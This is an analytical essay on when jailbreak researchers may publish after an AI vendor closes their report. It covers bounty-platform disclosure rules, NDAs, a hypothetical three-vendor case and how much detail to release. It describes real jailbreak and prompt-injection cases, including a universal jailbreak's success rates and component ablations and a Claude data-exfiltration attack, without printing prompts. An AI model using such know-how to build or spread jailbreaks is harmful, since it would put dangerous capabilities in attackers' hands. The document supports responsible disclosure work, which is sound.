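No clearinghouse sets publication dates for jailbreaks yet, so researchers must work out for themselves what they may publish after a vendor closes their report. Hanna's case is fairly easy, because Corvane closed her report as resolved and she hasn't signed an NDA. Many cases are harder, because the vendor may have closed the report without fixing anything, or the researcher may have agreed to stay silent even after a fix.

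### What a closed report tells the researcher

A report can end in at least six ways, and only a fix means that the flaw is gone.

| How it ended | What the researcher learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The vendor believes the reported jailbreak no longer works | Whether variations still work, and whether the fix will hold on later models |
| Duplicate | The vendor already knew about the flaw | Whether the vendor has fixed it, and who else has found it |
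| Out of scope | The programme doesn't handle this kind of problem | Whether anyone tested the jailbreak or passed it to the right team |
| Accepted risk | The vendor decided not to act | Whether it would decide differently for a more capable model |
| Not reproducible | The vendor's staff couldn't make the jailbreak work | How often they tried, and on which model |
| Abandoned | Someone stopped answering | Whether anyone assessed the jailbreak at all |

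The label on a report often doesn't show which of these happened. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, "Informative" covers both out-of-scope reports and risks that the vendor has accepted. HackerOne also applies it automatically if a researcher doesn't answer a request for more information within 30 days. A researcher who sees only "Informative" therefore can't tell whether any expert studied the jailbreak.

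"Duplicate" is also ambiguous. HackerOne allows the label when one fix resolves several reports, but HackenProof, another bounty platform, also uses it for flaws that someone reported elsewhere and the company hasn't fixed yet. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports about one type of weakness in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. If another researcher did report the same jailbreak, at least two people have found it, so keeping it secret probably protects the public less than the researcher had assumed.

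A vendor can also fail to reproduce a jailbreak by bad luck. If it works one time in five, five independent tries will all fail about a third of the time. A researcher can reduce this risk by stating the success rate and the exact model in the report.

Vendors sometimes close reports by mistake. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* instructs the software company's staff to reopen a report if a later one reveals that they wrongly closed it as informative, and to pay the second researcher for bringing the problem back to their attention.

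Even a "Resolved" status covers only the flaw described in the report. HackerOne requires a new report for any way around the fix. If a reworded version of Hanna's prompt still worked, her original report could stay "Resolved" while Corvane's model remained vulnerable.

### Contract, policy and professional norms

A researcher's duty to stay silent can come from a contract, from a platform's or vendor's policy, or from a professional norm. The penalty for breaking it depends on the source.

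Contracts include NDAs and the terms a researcher accepts when joining a programme. A company can sue over a broken contract and may also refuse to pay the bounty.

Platforms and vendors enforce their policies mainly by excluding people. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* sets a final warning for the first offence of publishing without coordination and a permanent ban for the second. Anyone who signs up agrees to this code under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), so on HackerOne much of the policy is part of the contract. A policy on a vendor's website is less binding on someone who never agreed to it, but ignoring it can still leave them without safe harbour. Anthropic, for example, offers safe harbour only to researchers who follow its disclosure policy, in which it asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until they have written notice from the company.

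Professional norms are what other researchers consider fair, and breaking them mainly damages a researcher's reputation. Trail of Bits, a security research company, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. Rapid7, another security company, says in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* that it normally publishes about 60 days after it first tries to contact the vendor privately, so a vendor can't postpone publication by ignoring its messages.

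A 90-day deadline is a norm, or at most the researcher's own policy, so it can't cancel a contract. An NDA without an end date, like the one for Anthropic's biology bounty, still applies after both the fix and the deadline. Transluce acknowledges in its 60-day policy that an NDA signed in return for special access may prevent it from following its usual practice.

Before signing an NDA, a researcher could ask for an end date, such as 90 days after the fix, or for the narrower terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. After signing, they can only ask the vendor for consent to publish, unless the law protects the disclosure. HackerOne says its disclosure rules don't override legally protected reports to government agencies.

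### HackerOne's disclosure rules

Anthropic runs both its biology bounty and its cyber jailbreak programme through HackerOne, so the platform's rules matter for jailbreaks as well as software flaws. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (current version dated 27 July 2026), either the researcher or the vendor can ask to publish a closed report, and what happens next depends on the programme's setting.

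| Programme's setting | Report closed as resolved | Report closed for any other reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (the default) | Becomes public within 30 days of the request if nobody objects | Becomes public only if both sides agree |
| Mutual agreement | Becomes public only if the vendor approves | Becomes public only if the vendor approves |
| Disabled | Stays private | Stays private |

An objection stops automatic publication, and the standards set no expiry date for it. The researcher can take the dispute to HackerOne's support staff but may not publish in the meantime. A programme's own policy overrides these general rules if they conflict.

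As a last resort, a researcher may publish if the vendor hasn't responded to a formal request for 180 days, the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days, and the programme's policy doesn't forbid it. The 2019 version, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, let researchers publish after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline, so a vendor couldn't prevent publication by replying every month that it had no date. The current wording probably lets a vendor do so, because each reply is a response.

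The 2019 version also allowed automatic publication of any closed report if nobody objected. The current version allows it only for resolved reports, so a vendor that leaves a flaw unfixed now has more control over publication than one that fixes it. The restriction protects users from attacks on unfixed flaws, but it removes some of the pressure to fix them.

HackerOne's standards allow a resolved report to become public without the vendor's active approval, but its code of conduct requires explicit approval before anyone publishes details, whatever the report's status. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* contains both rules. They may be compatible if the first covers only HackerOne's own copy of the report and the second covers anything the researcher publishes elsewhere, such as on a blog. A cautious researcher would make a formal request and get written approval for a separate article.

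Private programmes are stricter. According to HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, researchers who accept an invitation agree never to disclose the flaws they submit. HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join. The 2019 guidelines suggested reporting directly to the vendor instead, but warned that the programme's safe harbour might not apply.

### When "out of scope" leaves the researcher free

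Suppose Hanna had emailed her jailbreak to a company without signing anything, and the company had replied that jailbreaks were out of scope. She would probably not be bound by a confidentiality agreement, although the terms of her account with the company might still limit what she could publish. But the jailbreak would still work, so publishing the prompt would be as dangerous as before she reported it.

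If she had used a bounty platform, an out-of-scope decision probably wouldn't free her to publish. HackerOne's FAQ says that researchers still need permission to publish a report closed as informative or not applicable, even if they disagree with the decision. The *Standard Disclosure Terms* of Bugcrowd, another large platform, also apply to duplicate, out-of-scope and not-applicable submissions. Bugcrowd researchers must also stay silent if a programme's disclosure terms are missing or ambiguous.

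These rules let a vendor refuse responsibility for a jailbreak and still stop the researcher from discussing it. A reasonable argument for them is that vendors misclassify reports and a mistaken decision shouldn't immediately expose users, but that justifies only a delay. A fairer rule would give the vendor a few weeks to reconsider, then let the researcher publish at least a general description of the jailbreak.

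### What has happened after closed or ignored reports

The best-documented AI case of a researcher publishing after a report was closed involves a data leak, not a jailbreak. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could make Claude send a user's private data, including past conversations, to the attacker's account. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he reported this to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October 2025 and was told an hour later that it was out of scope because it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published his findings. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic then told him such data leaks were in scope and blamed a problem in its process.

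The case shows that an out-of-scope decision can be wrong, and that a vendor may reverse it after publication. Publication may not have been necessary, because an appeal might also have worked. Under HackerOne's current rules, Rehberger would have needed Anthropic's agreement to publish the article that exposed the company's mistake.

Reports that vendors leave open can also lead to publication. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and the company did not reply. He described its silence in AI Frontiers in August 2026 but kept the prompt private. CERT/CC also published its 2025 notice without statements from most vendors. It rated the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, so publication was less risky than it would be for a universal jailbreak that produces weapons instructions.

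Vendors and brokers publish too. Zhu and colleagues' study of retained capability drew partly on jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty. The people who found those jailbreaks may still need the company's consent to discuss them. 0DIN lists 92 of its disclosures as public and 767 as hidden. It offers paying customers access to the hidden ones, in some cases hundreds of days before the public, so a hidden report may still have many readers.

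In none of these cases did a researcher publish a universal jailbreak after the vendor closed the report as fixed. Such cases seem to be rare or hard to find, and NDAs may be one reason, so there is little direct evidence of how much harm such publications do.

### One jailbreak, three vendors

Suppose a researcher named Tomasz finds a jailbreak that works on models from three imaginary vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar. He emails a report to all three on 1 March without signing any NDAs. Alder fixes the problem on day 20. Birch closes the report as out of scope on day 5. Cedar never replies. The 90-day window ends on 30 May.

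| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Fixed on 21 March | Closed as out of scope on 6 March | None |
| Time passed by 30 May | 70 days since the fix | 85 days since closure | 90 days since the report |
| Does the jailbreak still work? | Probably not, if the fix has held | Probably | Unknown, because Cedar may have fixed it without replying |
| What Tomasz may owe the vendor by 30 May | Notice of the date and a chance to check his account of the fix | The same notice, and a second report addressed to its safety staff | The same notice, sent by several routes, and an attempt to reach it through a coordinator |

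Alder has had the time it needed to fix the jailbreak. If Tomasz considered only Alder and followed Trail of Bits' policy, he would publish the details on 20 April, 30 days after the fix. Anyone who read them could try the jailbreak the same day on Birch's and Cedar's models, which may still be vulnerable even though Alder has closed its report.

A bounty platform could cause this by accident. If Tomasz had reported to Alder through a HackerOne programme with the default setting, Alder could have asked to publish the resolved report on 21 March. If nobody objected, it would have become public by 20 April. Alder's own model was no longer vulnerable, so Alder would have little reason to object, and Tomasz would have to object himself. He could also ask for the limited version, which according to HackerOne's *Disclosure* shows only a summary and timeline, without comments or attachments. But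 even the summary can reveal how a jailbreak works.

Birch has a weak claim to more time because it declined to use the time it had. But the person who closed the report may handle only software flaws and may never have shown it to the safety team. Tomasz should send the report again well before 30 May, explain that the jailbreak worked on Birch's model, and give the publication date.

If Birch had used HackerOne, the 90-day window wouldn't help the researcher, because publishing an out-of-scope report requires the vendor's agreement. If the researcher had made a formal request on 6 March and Birch had ignored it, the 180-day wait would end on 2 September. If Birch had refused, the researcher would have no date for publishing.

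Cedar may have ignored the report or never seen it. Under Rapid7's policy, Tomasz could publish around 30 April, 60 days after his first attempt, but it would be better to ask a coordinator for help then. HackerOne has a service that tries several times over 30 days to reach an organisation that hasn't responded, so a request it accepted on 30 April would run until 30 May. HackerOne asks for details of the researcher's own attempts, so Tomasz should keep a record of them from the start.

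On 30 May, Tomasz can reasonably disclose that the jailbreak exists, that he reported it to three vendors, and how each responded. Any further delay would mainly protect Birch and Cedar from criticism. How much he should reveal about the jailbreak itself is a separate decision, because it still works on at least one company's model and the people it could harm aren't responsible for Birch's refusal or Cedar's silence.

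### Checks before publishing

The three-vendor case suggests five checks. Some are already standard practice in software security, and others are proposals for jailbreaks.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Read the terms of every channel used | Established norm |
| Tell the other affected vendors | Established norm, although some contracts may forbid it |
| Give notice of the publication date | Established norm |
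| Retest current models shortly before publication | Proposal, which extends the usual check that a software fix works |
| Let vendors correct facts but not block publication | Proposal, with some precedent at CERT/CC |

HackerOne tells researchers to read a programme's disclosure terms before they join and again before they bring up publication. The second reading is useful because terms change. For instance, Anthropic tells researchers in its bounty policy to follow HackerOne's standards, and a new version of those standards took effect less than three months after Anthropic updated the policy.

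Researchers should ideally tell all affected vendors on the same day, as Tomasz did, and before signing an agreement with any of them. Anthropic's disclosure policy encourages this, but other programmes may be less permissive, and HackerOne forbids sharing details from a private programme with anyone outside it. A researcher who has already signed should get written permission before contacting the others.

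Researchers should give notice of a publication date without attaching conditions. HackerOne treats threatening to publish unless paid more as a serious violation that can lead to permanent removal, and Anthropic's safe harbour excludes researchers who make threats. Tomasz can avoid misunderstanding by stating the date, outlining what he plans to publish and asking only for corrections. Two weeks' notice seems reasonable for vendors that have already had the report for months.

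Retesting matters because vendors replace their models often. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues had found on its predecessor, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as before in the other four domains. A researcher who retested only biology questions could wrongly conclude that the safeguards had improved everywhere.

A few failed tries also prove little. If a jailbreak still works one time in ten and the tries are independent, ten tries will all fail about 35% of the time, and thirty will all fail about 4% of the time. But HackerOne tells researchers not to retest a flaw without the programme's approval, and repeated harmful requests can get an account banned. If the vendor won't allow a retest, the researcher can ask it to confirm in writing which current models have the fix, and say in the publication that nobody independent has checked the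 fix.

The last proposal conflicts most directly with platform rules. HackerOne gives most vendors a veto and tells researchers not to write anything that damages a programme's reputation. An accurate account of a vendor closing a serious report within an hour could damage its reputation. CERT/CC handled a disagreement better in 2025, when it printed DeepSeek's view of the finding and published its notice anyway. Tomasz could do the same. If Birch shows he has the wrong closing date, he should correct it. If Birch objects only to being named, he can print its objection and still publish on 30 May.

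## Should the method be published and the scripts withheld?

On 30 May Tomasz can name the three vendors and describe how each responded, but he still has to decide how much to say about the jailbreak. A common compromise is to publish an explanation of the method and withhold the ready-made script.

Publishing the method and withholding the scripts is a sensible default once every affected vendor has fixed the problem. It is riskier while the jailbreak still works on any vendor's model, because a skilled reader may be able to rebuild the scripts from the method.

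### Seven levels of detail

Between a bare announcement and a complete release, a researcher can stop at several points.

| What the researcher publishes | Who benefits | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Users and policymakers learn that the safeguards failed | Confirmation that a search can succeed |
| Which models it affects, and how often it works | Businesses can compare models, and policymakers can see which vendors lag behind | A list of the easiest targets |
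| The general class of technique | Defenders know which tests to repeat | A narrower search |
| The method | Defenders can look for variations, and researchers can study the cause | The idea, though they still have to write and test a prompt |
| The full prompt | Other researchers can replicate the result and check the fix | An attack they can copy |
| Working code | Testers can run hundreds of requests at once | The same automation |
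| Harmful outputs | Specialists can check whether the answers are correct | The dangerous information itself |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Information Hazards* (2011) that true information can cause harm when it spreads, or help someone cause it. Three of his categories fit these levels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Prompts, code and harmful outputs are in this category. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as a method, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something useful to them, even if it is already known. A ranking of badly protected models does this, so even the less detailed levels carry some risk.

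Harmful outputs deserve the most caution because attackers can still use them after the jailbreak is blocked. AI Frontiers warns that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, attackers could use it to collect dangerous information before the vendor blocks it. Researchers rarely need to publish harmful outputs. They can show that the model keeps its abilities by reporting its scores on harmless questions, and a specialist can check the harmful outputs in private, as a SecureBio biologist did for Barton-Cooper.

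The second level, models and success rates, already gives the public much of what it needs. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows which models withstood attack. FAR.AI published it with a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Businesses and governments can act on both without seeing any jailbreak prompts.

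Vendors can also stop at this level of detail. Anthropic published what Amazon's technique had made Fable 5 do and how often the new classifier blocks that technique, but not the prompts.

### What Barton-Cooper published

Barton-Cooper almost published his jailbreak by accident. He had planned to release the code of a tool he built for other safety research. In September 2025 he discovered that a few hours of changes would turn a prompt in that code into a universal jailbreak. If he had already released the tool, anyone could have made the same changes. He now advises researchers who build tools that provoke bad behaviour to ask how much work it would take to turn those tools into jailbreaks.

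He began reporting the jailbreak to vendors that month, through official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Some vendors fixed the flaw, while others released new models without addressing it.

In 2026 he published the success rates for all 23 models. He named the broad types of technique, citing earlier papers, and printed short extracts from harmful answers without the quantities and procedures. He withheld the full prompt and, by not explaining how its parts work together, much of the method.

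He said he published this much because every individual technique was already public, the results could help vendors and warn everyone else, and he had tried to reach the affected companies first. He remained unsure how much to publish, and acknowledged that even a table of results could direct attackers to the weakest models.

The techniques were public, but that is only a partial defence. His test suggests that combining them can still work on models that may have been trained to resist each one, so the combination is the valuable part. He withheld it, and he was right to be stricter than the usual compromise because the jailbreak still worked on some current models.

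AI safety institutes and affected vendors can ask the researcher for an unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. He had already sent the prompt to the affected vendors he could reach. He thinks something is missing when an independent researcher has to make these decisions alone.

### The argument for the compromise

The argument for publishing the method and withholding the script has three premises:

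1. Defenders learn mainly from the method.
2. Attackers need more time or skill if they don't have the script.
3. Researchers can share the script privately with the people who need it.

If all three are true, withholding the script hinders defenders little and attackers more. But this only shows that publishing the method alone is better than publishing it with the script, not that it is better than telling only the vendors.

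Publishing the method is justified only if it helps people whom the researcher can't reach privately. These could include developers of small models, companies that build their own filters around someone else's model, and academics who study why safeguards fail. Tomasz couldn't list all of them, let alone write to them. If a jailbreak depended on a quirk of one company's model, hardly anyone else would need the method, and the case for publishing it would be much weaker.

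### What do defenders need?

A vendor needs the script first, because without it the vendor's staff may fail to reproduce the jailbreak and close the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, but defenders can do this only if someone gives them the examples. FAR.AI recommends that vendors turn the jailbreaks they find into reusable templates and run them against future models, which also requires the full text.

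The method becomes more useful once the vendor has blocked the original prompt and wants to block variations of it. Kumari reports that Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and that the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. At that scale, one more example adds little, but a vendor that knows why a jailbreak works can write thousands of related prompts to test.

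Barton-Cooper's work also shows how much a public description can lose when the author removes the sensitive parts. He removed the six components of his prompt one at a time and measured what happened, with the models' reasoning switched off. Taking out the most important component lowered the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 100% to about 2%, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 96% to 47%. Another component made no difference to any model. These results would tell a vendor which part of the prompt to defend against, and that the answer varies between models. (Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may explain part of the effect.)

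Readers of the public version can't tell what any of the six components are. They learn that one of them matters enormously but can't build a defence against it, whereas vendors with the full report can. So the first premise holds for most outside defenders if the published method is specific enough to use, but not for the vendors and testers who have to reproduce the attack.

### How much does the missing script slow attackers?

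How long withholding a script delays attackers depends mainly on the model. A universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is so easy to find that withholding one script does little to protect the public. Publishing a script for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would give attackers something they might otherwise need a specialist to produce.

A script also reduces the attacker's risk of getting caught, because a copied prompt may work on the first try, without a string of failed requests that the vendor's monitoring could detect.

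Research on software supports the idea that ready-made code matters. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2021) built the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a statistical model that estimates whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the year after it becomes public. In the first version, with other factors in the model equal, public proof-of-concept code multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5, and code in a ready-to-use attack tool multiplied them by about 7.4. A 1% chance of exploitation would rise to about 4% with a proof of concept, and to about 25% with both kinds of code.

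These figures are correlations, and publishing the code may not have caused all of the difference, because people prefer to write code for flaws that attackers already want to use. The comparison with jailbreaks is also imperfect. A software proof of concept may only crash a program, so an attacker has to develop it further. A jailbreak prompt that proves the flaw is often the finished attack, which makes it more like the code in an attack tool.

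When researchers publish a description of a software flaw without code, a public script evidently doesn't follow in most cases. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) found in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* that only about 4% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within a year. However, many flaws are too minor for anyone to bother writing an exploit, and criminals don't publish everything they write.

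There is less evidence about jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine, citing research by the security company Cato Networks, reports that a Russian-speaking cybercriminal posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum and within three months was selling an attack tool built on it. The case shows how quickly a jailbreak can become a product, but because the seller was reusing their own work, it isn't evidence that publishing the tutorial helped anyone else.

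### Who should get the script privately?

The affected vendors should get the withheld material, along with government institutes that test models and, ideally, a few independent testers who can check the fix. Some channels for sharing it already exist. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, before Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak, and posted a progress update in February 2026. It isn't public whether any member passed his prompt on to the others.

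Private sharing leaves out the people the researcher doesn't know about, and it is hard for one person to do well. Barton-Cooper asks applicants for a name, an organisation and a purpose, but a dishonest applicant can supply all three. An individual can at least check that a request comes from the organisation's own email domain and telephone the sender. A public institute could also check identities and record who received which version.

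A script also becomes harder to keep secret as more people receive it. If a script sent to 200 people leaks, attackers will have it while many honest researchers still don't. Researchers who share a script therefore need to decide who can do something useful with it. A vendor can block it and an institute can verify the result, but a policymaker usually only needs to know the findings.

### Could someone rebuild the script from the method?

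The most serious objection to this compromise is that a jailbreak prompt is just text, so a clear explanation of how it works may give readers most of what they need to write a working version. Before publishing, Barton-Cooper worried that even his redacted account might be enough for someone to build a similar attack.

Householder and colleagues' 4% figure predates AI models that let attackers turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, so it probably overstates how much withholding a script protects against attacks today. Anthropic also notes that people can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports, which is one reason it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

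No one seems to have measured how often an AI model can rebuild a jailbreak from a published description. The nearest evidence comes from the automated searches by FAR.AI and OpenAI, which started without such a description and had little or no success against the best-protected models. A published method would make these searches easier by narrowing them, but it is unclear how much easier.

An attacker's ability to rebuild the script matters most while the jailbreak still works. Suppose Cedar needs another 60 days to fix the problem, and a skilled attacker can rebuild Tomasz's script from his article in three days. Withholding the script leaves that attacker 57 days to use the jailbreak instead of 60. It also stops people who can't rebuild the script, but only until someone posts a rebuilt copy.

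After a vendor fixes its model, rebuilding the old prompt no longer helps much against that model. The method is then dangerous mainly if it leads to a variation that the fix misses, or if it works on a model whose vendor never heard about it. So the publication date can matter more than whether the researcher includes the script.

Tomasz could check how much his article gives away by asking a trusted colleague who hasn't seen the prompt to reconstruct it from the draft and, with the vendor's permission, test the result. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, publishing the draft is close to publishing the prompt itself. If they fail after several days, he has some evidence that withholding the prompt helps, though a more skilled attacker could still succeed.

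### What if somebody else already has it?

Withholding anything is less useful when others can discover it independently. Barton-Cooper reports that he discovered his jailbreak shortly before Pliny published an independently developed jailbreak of GPT-5.2 built on similar ideas. If two people found similar approaches within a short time, others probably have too.

Publication still makes a difference. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, far more people exploited these flaws, and the number of attacks on them rose by up to 100,000 times.

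The study measured disclosure in general and did not isolate the effect of publishing code. The largest increases in attacks also started from very low numbers. But the study does show that when "attackers already know", it can mean that only a few people know. A researcher who finds evidence that someone else has discovered the same jailbreak should ask whether it is circulating widely or only among a few specialists.

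A published script may also stay useful for longer than its author expects. 0DIN counted 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension of Fable 5 interrupted the testing. Vendors are making progress by this count, but the number fell by only 30% between the two Opus models. The counts don't show how many of the same jailbreaks still worked on the next model, and 0DIN sells a product for finding jailbreaks. Even so, the counts are a reason to doubt that a script becomes harmless when the next model comes out.

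### Can other researchers check a result without the script?

Withholding the script makes replication difficult. Barton-Cooper's readers, for example, can't run his prompt, so if it stops working on Grok, nobody else can tell whether the vendor improved its safeguards generally or only blocked that text.

Researchers can make their results partly checkable without publishing the prompt. They can report the test questions, model versions, dates, number of tries and scoring rule, so that others can run the same test with a different jailbreak. They can also ask an institute or another laboratory to repeat the original test and publish the outcome. This is less open than ordinary replication, since readers have to trust whoever did the checking, but it is much better than trusting the finder alone.

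Tomasz could also publish a cryptographic hash of his prompt on the day he reports it. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text produces a completely different code. If he released the prompt years later, readers could check it against the hash to confirm that it was the same one. This would prove that he had the prompt when he reported it, but not that the prompt worked.

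Some research can be checked with a different jailbreak from the one originally used. Nikolić and colleagues could publish their benchmark because it measures how jailbreaks affect answers to harmless questions, and other researchers can run it with whatever jailbreaks they have. A claim about one specific prompt is harder to check without that prompt.

### How publication changes the severity grade

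Publishing a jailbreak can change two of its scores on Anthropic's severity scale, including discoverability, which is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. If Tomasz publishes a complete method, that score rises even if he withholds the prompt.

The other is ease of weaponization, which measures the effort and skill an attacker needs after obtaining what Anthropic calls the "recipe". Someone who has only read the method still has to write, test and correct a prompt, and having the script removes much of that work. Publishing the script therefore makes the technique easier to weaponize as well as easier to find.

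Because the scale adds the scores together, publishing a jailbreak can raise its grade even if the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. But a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at the bottom of the scale even if everybody has the script, so a prompt that only produces textbook material is a good candidate for full release.

The same rule would give more attention to a researcher who posts a jailbreak publicly than to one who keeps quiet. Anthropic plans to use the grades to decide how fast to respond, and keeping quiet lowers the score, so it might also delay the fix. Vendors could avoid rewarding publication by estimating how soon someone else would find the technique, instead of lowering the score fully because the reporter kept quiet.

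The Frontier Model Forum's version may differ slightly. According to Kumari, its ease-of-discovery score covers how easily others can find and reproduce the technique. If so, a vague article would raise the score less than a detailed one, even though both make the jailbreak public.

### Pliny's withheld technique

One option is to publish only that a jailbreak exists. Pliny the Liberator did this in July 2026, when he said that he had a universal technique and was withholding it for a disclosure period. No vendor or independent tester seems to have confirmed the technique, and there seems to be no reliable public account of what happened when the period ended.

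Anthropic had disputed Pliny's June claim about Fable 5, although that doesn't show that his July claim was false. Pliny has a long record of jailbreaking models, and Barton-Cooper treats his GPT-5.2 jailbreak as genuine. But his July announcement alone doesn't show which kind of "universal" he meant.

Waiting was the right choice if the technique worked. Pliny could have made his claim easier to assess without revealing the technique by naming the vendors he had told, giving the date the waiting period would end and defining "universal". An independent tester could have confirmed the success rate. Without such details, users can't act on the announcement, though it still gives attackers a reason to keep looking.

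He reportedly also mentioned being worried about bans on models. That was understandable a few weeks after the suspension of Fable 5, but withholding a technique from the public doesn't remove the risk. The government acted on Fable 5 after learning of Amazon's confidential report.

### The case for releasing everything

Supporters of full release can point out that companies have dismissed reports, left them unanswered and disputed their severity. A working prompt is hard to dismiss because any journalist, customer or official can try it. Publishing the prompt also gets it to every small developer on the same day, lets researchers replicate the result and frees the finder from deciding who deserves access. If attackers already have equivalent jailbreaks, withholding the scripts mostly keeps them from honest people.

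Software security practice supports publishing the method and withholding the scripts more than it supports releasing everything. Anthropic writes that the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It cites a similar position from the US government. Responsible disclosure normally means that the vendor gets time to respond and that the finder leaves out the working attack.

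Publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that researchers can't assume the same of AI research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they argue that publication helps whichever side can make better use of it. That depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether defenders have an effective countermeasure.

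By this test, jailbreaks of hosted models resemble software flaws because defenders have a countermeasure, but using a jailbreak script takes less skill. The countermeasure helps only if vendors take the report seriously, which Birch and Cedar haven't done.

Full release is reasonable for jailbreaks that give attackers no uplift. It is also reasonable for those that work only on downloaded models, which attackers can already retrain, as long as the researcher has checked that the prompt doesn't transfer. In other cases, the main advantage of full release is that it puts pressure on the vendor. A researcher can apply pressure without giving anyone instructions by publishing the success rate, the date of the report and the vendor's reply, and inviting an institute to confirm them. That would have embarrassed SpaceXAI almost as much as a published prompt.

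### The case for publishing nothing

Tomasz can publish next year if withholding the method turns out to be a mistake, but he can't withdraw it once thousands of people have read it. He can privately give the affected vendors everything they need, and it's uncertain how much publication would help defenders he doesn't know about. If the jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, even a small chance of enabling an attack could outweigh many useful citations.

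Bostrom's work on information hazards supports this caution, since even an idea without details can be dangerous. But his paper catalogues harms and doesn't measure the benefits of the same information, so by itself it can't show that publishing nothing is better.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it's a bad idea. Suppose five researchers independently find the same jailbreak and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is a good reason for finders to consult others before they publish, and another reason to have a clearinghouse.

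By the same calculation, the case for withholding is weaker if somebody else is likely to publish anyway, because defenders who learned nothing from the careful researchers will be unprepared. A rule against publishing any details may also lead some people to publish all of them. AI Frontiers says that many jailbreakers already post their findings on X rather than accept an indefinite NDA. It also cites an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can follow when vendors make legal threats or break their promises.

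Most arguments for keeping a jailbreak secret apply much less to the fact that a vendor took six months to fix it, so complete silence makes sense only for a limited time.

For a biological jailbreak that still works, it may be right to withhold the method indefinitely as well as the scripts. The possible harm is extreme, few outsiders could safely test a defence, and the vendors and institutes that can are easy to list. The case for publishing the method is stronger for a cyber jailbreak that vendors have fixed, because many more defenders can use the method and the answers the jailbreak produces usually become somewhat less useful to attackers as software owners install patches.

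Corvane has closed Hanna's report as resolved. If her prompt doesn't work on other companies' models, she can publish the method and share the prompt only with testers, once she has confirmed the fix and checked a few variations. Tomasz's jailbreak probably still works on Birch's model, so on 30 May he should publish the vendors' responses and the success rates without the method, and send the full report to an institute that can confirm it.

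He shouldn't let Birch keep the method secret forever by refusing to fix the problem. If the jailbreak starts circulating publicly, withholding his explanation will protect very few people, and other developers will need it. Until then, he can retest with permission every few months, report publicly whether Birch has made progress, and tell Birch's larger customers that the model is still vulnerable.
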